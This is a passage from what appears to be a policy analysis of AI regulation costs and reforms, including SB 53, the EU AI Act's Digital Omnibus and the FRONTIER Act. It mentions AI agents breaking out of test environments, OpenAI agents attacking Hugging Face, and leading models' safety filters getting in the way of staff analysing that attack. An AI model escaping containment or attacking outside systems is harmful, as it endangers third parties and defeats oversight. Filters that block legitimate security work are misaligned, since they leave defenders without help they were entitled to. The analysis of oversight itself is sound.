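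Smaller organizations can also defend themselves. Hugging Face is much smaller than OpenAI, and it detected and stopped the attack itself. When its staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters interfered, according to The Record, so they used open-source models instead.

The exemptions still leave gaps. A small frontier developer has to report incidents but doesn't have to look for dangerous abilities, so it could comply fully while knowing very little about its model. Developers below the compute threshold don't have to report at all, however capable their models are.

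The reporting system may cover few companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. That count is based on public information about training compute, and it leaves out Anthropic, which had already published a framework for complying with SB 53. If companies don't disclose their compute, neither the public nor an employee can be sure which of them have to report.

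All the breakouts described here involved OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. This doesn't show that small developers' models are safer, because large companies run more agents, have more people looking for problems and attract more journalists. But it does suggest that the first step should be to define reportable incidents so that they clearly include near misses. That would have produced a report about Hugging Face, while removing the exemptions for startups wouldn't have, because OpenAI already had every duty that SB 53 imposes on a large developer.

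## Can the rules cost less or protect more?

Any change to these laws has a price, including wider incident reporting. A break-even test shows how much safer a duty must make people to be worth its cost. The duty pays for itself if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the yearly fall in the probability of a harm, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the yearly cost of the duty.

In an invented example, ten developers each spend $2 million a year on reporting, or $20 million in total, to help prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. That is about the smallest property loss that the state laws call catastrophic. To break even, reporting must cut the yearly chance of the disaster by two percentage points ($20 million / $1 billion), for example from 5% to 3%.

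The larger the potential loss, the easier it is for the rules to justify their cost. The last column of the table assumes that reporting removes 13% of the risk, as it did for serious injuries in mines. Nobody knows whether it would reduce AI risk by as much.

| Loss | Cut needed in the yearly chance | Starting chance needed for a 13% cut to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 percentage points | 15% |
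| $10 billion | 0.2 points | 1.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.02 points | 0.15% |
| $1 trillion | 0.002 points | 0.015% |

Spending $20 million on reporting is hard to justify if it only prevents billion-dollar disasters, because the chance of one would have to be 15% every year, which seems high. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the spending would be justified even if one were likely only about once in 650 years.

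Lawmakers can also apply the test to one duty at a time. The transparency report and incident procedure cost a small frontier developer $5,700 by the earlier estimate, so they would break even if they prevented only one $1 billion disaster in about 175,000 years.

The test leaves out who pays and who benefits, the startups that a rule discourages, and the false confidence that a bad safety document can create. It also doesn't count what lawmakers learn from the reports, which is much of the case for SB 53. Most importantly, nobody can measure Δ*p* for rare catastrophes, so people who disagree about it will get different answers from the test. The test is more useful for comparing reforms, because a cheaper way to get the same information is better whatever the risk is.

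### Cheaper paperwork

A template saves a developer from working out what a vague requirement means. Europe's Code of Practice already includes a form for documenting models, and the Commission has published a template for the training-content summary. A template would save a small frontier developer in the US little, since the seven-item report is already close to one.

Templates would help readers more. Every large developer could fill in the same form, stating which version of a model it tested for the ability to help with biological weapons, how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how often it succeeded. Companies could still choose their own tests, but readers would know when two results weren't comparable. Staff might fill in the form without looking for hazards, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case, so it would need space for dangers its designers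 hadn't thought of.

Several governments could also accept one filing. Larkspur, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, sends internal-use summaries to three state offices every quarter. If each of the twelve filings took a lawyer 20 hours, sending one shared filing each quarter would save at most $16,000 a year, almost nothing for Larkspur. A shared incident form would help more, because the engineers trying to contain a model also have to answer officials' questions. New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours to report an incident, and a developer that meets that deadline also meets California's. The states would still have to agree on who keeps the report confidential and who acts on it.

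Help centres mostly benefit companies that the laws don't cover, which would otherwise pay a lawyer to find that out. The European Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk for such questions. But if a regulator can still fine a company that relied on a wrong answer, the company will probably hire a lawyer anyway.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision, so the regulator sees problems before customers do. The AI Act generally lets small companies take part for free, and it exempts participants from its fines if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. But a sandbox with 20 places can't help hundreds of startups, and few regulators have the staff or computers to supervise tests of a frontier model.

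### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has tried to cut costs mainly through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted it in June, and the Council, which represents member governments, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The new dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

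| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

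The Omnibus also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and restricts AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

The eight-person startup that ranks job applicants gains 16 months. Koen Cobbaert of Philips estimated running costs of €71,400 a year for a 100-person company, and at that rate the delay saves about €95,000. The startup must still pay the larger set-up cost later. The lab in Lyon and the startup with $3 billion in funding get no extra time, because their duties concern general-purpose models.

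Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Her criticism is mostly fair, and a much-quoted saving of €5 billion by 2029 is not evidence against it, because that figure is for a wider package that also amends privacy and data rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

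The extra time is useful if Europe finishes its technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so it doesn't have to guess what a regulator will accept. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, for quality management systems, which are the main item in the €400,000 estimate. The others were still in development, and the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

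The original Act already gave small companies some relief that cost forecasts tend to leave out. A company with fewer than ten employees can simplify parts of its quality management system. Under the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a small company is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. If the job-ranking startup has €1 million in turnover, it can be fined at most €30,000.

### Compliance by software

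Marino and Lane think people can't check AI systems fast enough by hand, because the systems change constantly and may combine dozens of models. They propose software in which an "Inspector" compares the system with the law and describes any faults. A "Mechanic" then repairs them, for example by removing bad training data, and the Inspector checks again.

They expect this to make compliance cheaper and catch violations before anyone gets hurt. But the Inspector needs complete and current information about the system, and some of that comes from suppliers who may be wrong or dishonest. Confirming a supplier's claim about a confidential dataset without seeing the data is an open research problem.

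The worst mistake is passing a system that breaks the law, because the Mechanic then leaves it alone. If 200 hiring tools broke a rule and the software caught 90% of them, the other 20 would go on sale with a passing result that their makers could show to customers.

Frontier reporting is harder to automate than record-keeping for a hiring tool. Software can check that a safety framework covers all ten topics in SB 53, but not whether the company's limit on acceptable risk is sensible. A language model could draft Larkspur's quarterly summary in minutes, but drafting it is how the engineer found forty contractors with access to unreleased weights. A company that automates the drafting may therefore lose the report's main safety benefit.

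### Would one federal law be cheaper?

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed such a law for AI, so SB 53 remained in force and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group's argument is broadly right, although an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has authorized it to.

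In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of feedback, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has narrower preemption and clearer auditing rules than the draft, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for another safety bill on November 19, and Senator Maria Cantwell has also proposed a framework.

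The argument for preemption is that different rules in each state are "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" (Londono, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Cato Institute, 2026). Preempting the three states' frontier laws would save only a modest amount, because they share so much text. Most startups would save nothing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would block state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The job-ranking startup would therefore still have to follow Colorado's law and any others like it.

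How preempting state laws affects safety depends on what replaces them. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations asked for a federal minimum that states can exceed and for mandatory independent audits (ARI (2026)). ARI also objects that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

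The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If it preempted state laws on the first day, developers could spend six months or more without either the state rules or the federal ones. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases therefore wants the state laws to stay until their replacements are ready.

The summary also describes a ban on "new" state obligations but names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as its targets, which leaves unclear whether those three laws would remain in force. It says the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but mentions no power to lower it, even though most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan.

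### Outside checks, and who pays for them

Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that California needs independent ways to verify what companies claim. They say the state will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that can check those claims.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal for third-party verification. It sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both measured over 36 months.

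| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and a licensed verifier |

The verifier would do much more than Illinois's auditor. It would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days.

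However, the standard for "good enough" is weak. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate both, and a very profitable model could pass even if it exposed other people to a large danger. Outside testers also can't prove that a model has no hidden goals.

Under the bill, each developer would hire its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please the client. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case under a similar arrangement. The bill would require the government to license verifiers and the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent they are. Having the regulator choose the verifier and pay it from a levy on developers would be a stronger protection. New York already plans a similar charge on large developers to fund its office.

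A levy based on revenue would also be easier on smaller companies. An audit costing $180,000, the earlier rough estimate for Illinois, is 0.009% of Larkspur's revenue but 0.45% for a startup with $40 million in revenue. With a levy, Larkspur would pay 50 times as much as the startup.

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, says it covers only a "handful of companies", not startups (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). That is nearly true, but the startup with $3 billion in funding and $30 million in yearly revenue would pass $50 million in total revenue during its second year at that rate. Once it had also spent $1 billion on development, the bill would require it to have a safety framework and a yearly audit, neither of which the state laws would require.

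Smaller developers could find it harder to get their models tested, even if they are exempt from the rules. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the largest labs would hire many of them. A small lab that wanted a voluntary test to reassure a hospital might then have to pay more or wait longer. Governments could reserve some of their own testers' time for such labs.

### Better reports, and people to read them

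Some changes to the rules would cost far less than an audit. Zhu found that companies often revise their safety frameworks without fully announcing what changed, so lawmakers could require a list of every change, with the old and new wording side by side. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each of the 42 material changes in the OpenAI revision could explain them all for about $2,100.

Requiring developers to list changes to their published safety frameworks looks like the best value of any reform here. It wouldn't affect small developers, because only large ones have to publish a framework. A company could respond by making vaguer promises that it never needs to change. It could also bury an important change among dozens of trivial ones, so the list should put weakened and deleted commitments first.

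Near-miss reporting is also fairly cheap. If the whole industry had 30 breakouts from test environments a year and each report took 40 hours of a lawyer's time, the total would be about $120,000. Developers would also have to investigate each breakout properly, which costs more, but a careful company does that anyway. It is harder to define a near miss in a way that leaves out thousands of harmless blocked commands. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists loss of control and theft of model weights as critical safety incidents, with no stated requirement that anyone be hurt. If the bill's text does the same, it would come much closer than SB 53 to covering the attack on Hugging Face.

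More reports help only if somebody competent reads them. Ten specialists could compare reports, ask for missing details and warn other companies. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $2.5 million a year, an eighth of the $20 million that the ten developers in the example spend on writing reports.

Hiring experts may be harder than paying for them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator that relies on a few experts can lose most of its knowledge when two of them resign, and experts who expect to work for a lab later may treat it leniently.

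### a16z's alternatives

The venture capital firm a16z would replace most safety disclosures with a short fact sheet. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggests six items:

- the date when the model's training data ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- where the company has its headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- results on standard, widely accepted tests

Only developers of base models would have to publish the sheet. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would be exempt, because it often doesn't know how the original developer trained the model.

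The sheet might take a developer a day or two to complete, and it would help customers check whether a model is current. It overlaps with the seven items that SB 53 already requires from small frontier developers. Because Perault mentions no compute threshold, the proposal could cover more small developers than SB 53 does. But readers couldn't learn from the six items whether a model can help make a biological weapon, unless lawmakers counted tests for that among the standard ones. It would be reasonable to require the sheet for ordinary models, but it would be a poor substitute for a frontier developer's risk assessment.

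Perault thinks many AI disclosure requirements would fail in court, as two California requirements did, because they make developers speculate about future harms. The First Amendment limits when the US government can force a company to speak, and courts are most tolerant of disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a rule that made online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report their policies on contested kinds of speech.

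A release date and a test result are facts, but a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. On the other hand, both blocked rules concerned what other people say online, while a safety framework describes the company's own product and precautions. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by asking for more results and fewer predictions, which would also make the documents more useful.

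a16z's other proposal is to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Fraud, hacking and job discrimination are illegal with or without AI, and regulators can punish whoever commits them. This approach needs no compute threshold, so it also covers misuse of a small or very efficient model. A lab that only trains models would have little paperwork.

Startups as a group might not save money, though. Colorado's use-based law covers the job-ranking startup, which has no duties under SB 53. More such rules would move costs from companies that train models to the much larger number that build products with them.

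The main objection to rules on use is that they take effect only after a dangerous model exists. If its weights are public, nobody can recall them, and a fine for misusing AI won't deter someone planning a mass killing. Some dangers also don't involve a user. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had sold its research prototype to anyone.

Use-based rules work well for harms that are common and at least partly reversible. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a biased tool rejected, and a regulator can learn from many similar complaints. But prosecuting someone for a biological attack can't undo the deaths, so somebody has to examine the model for that kind of harm before release.
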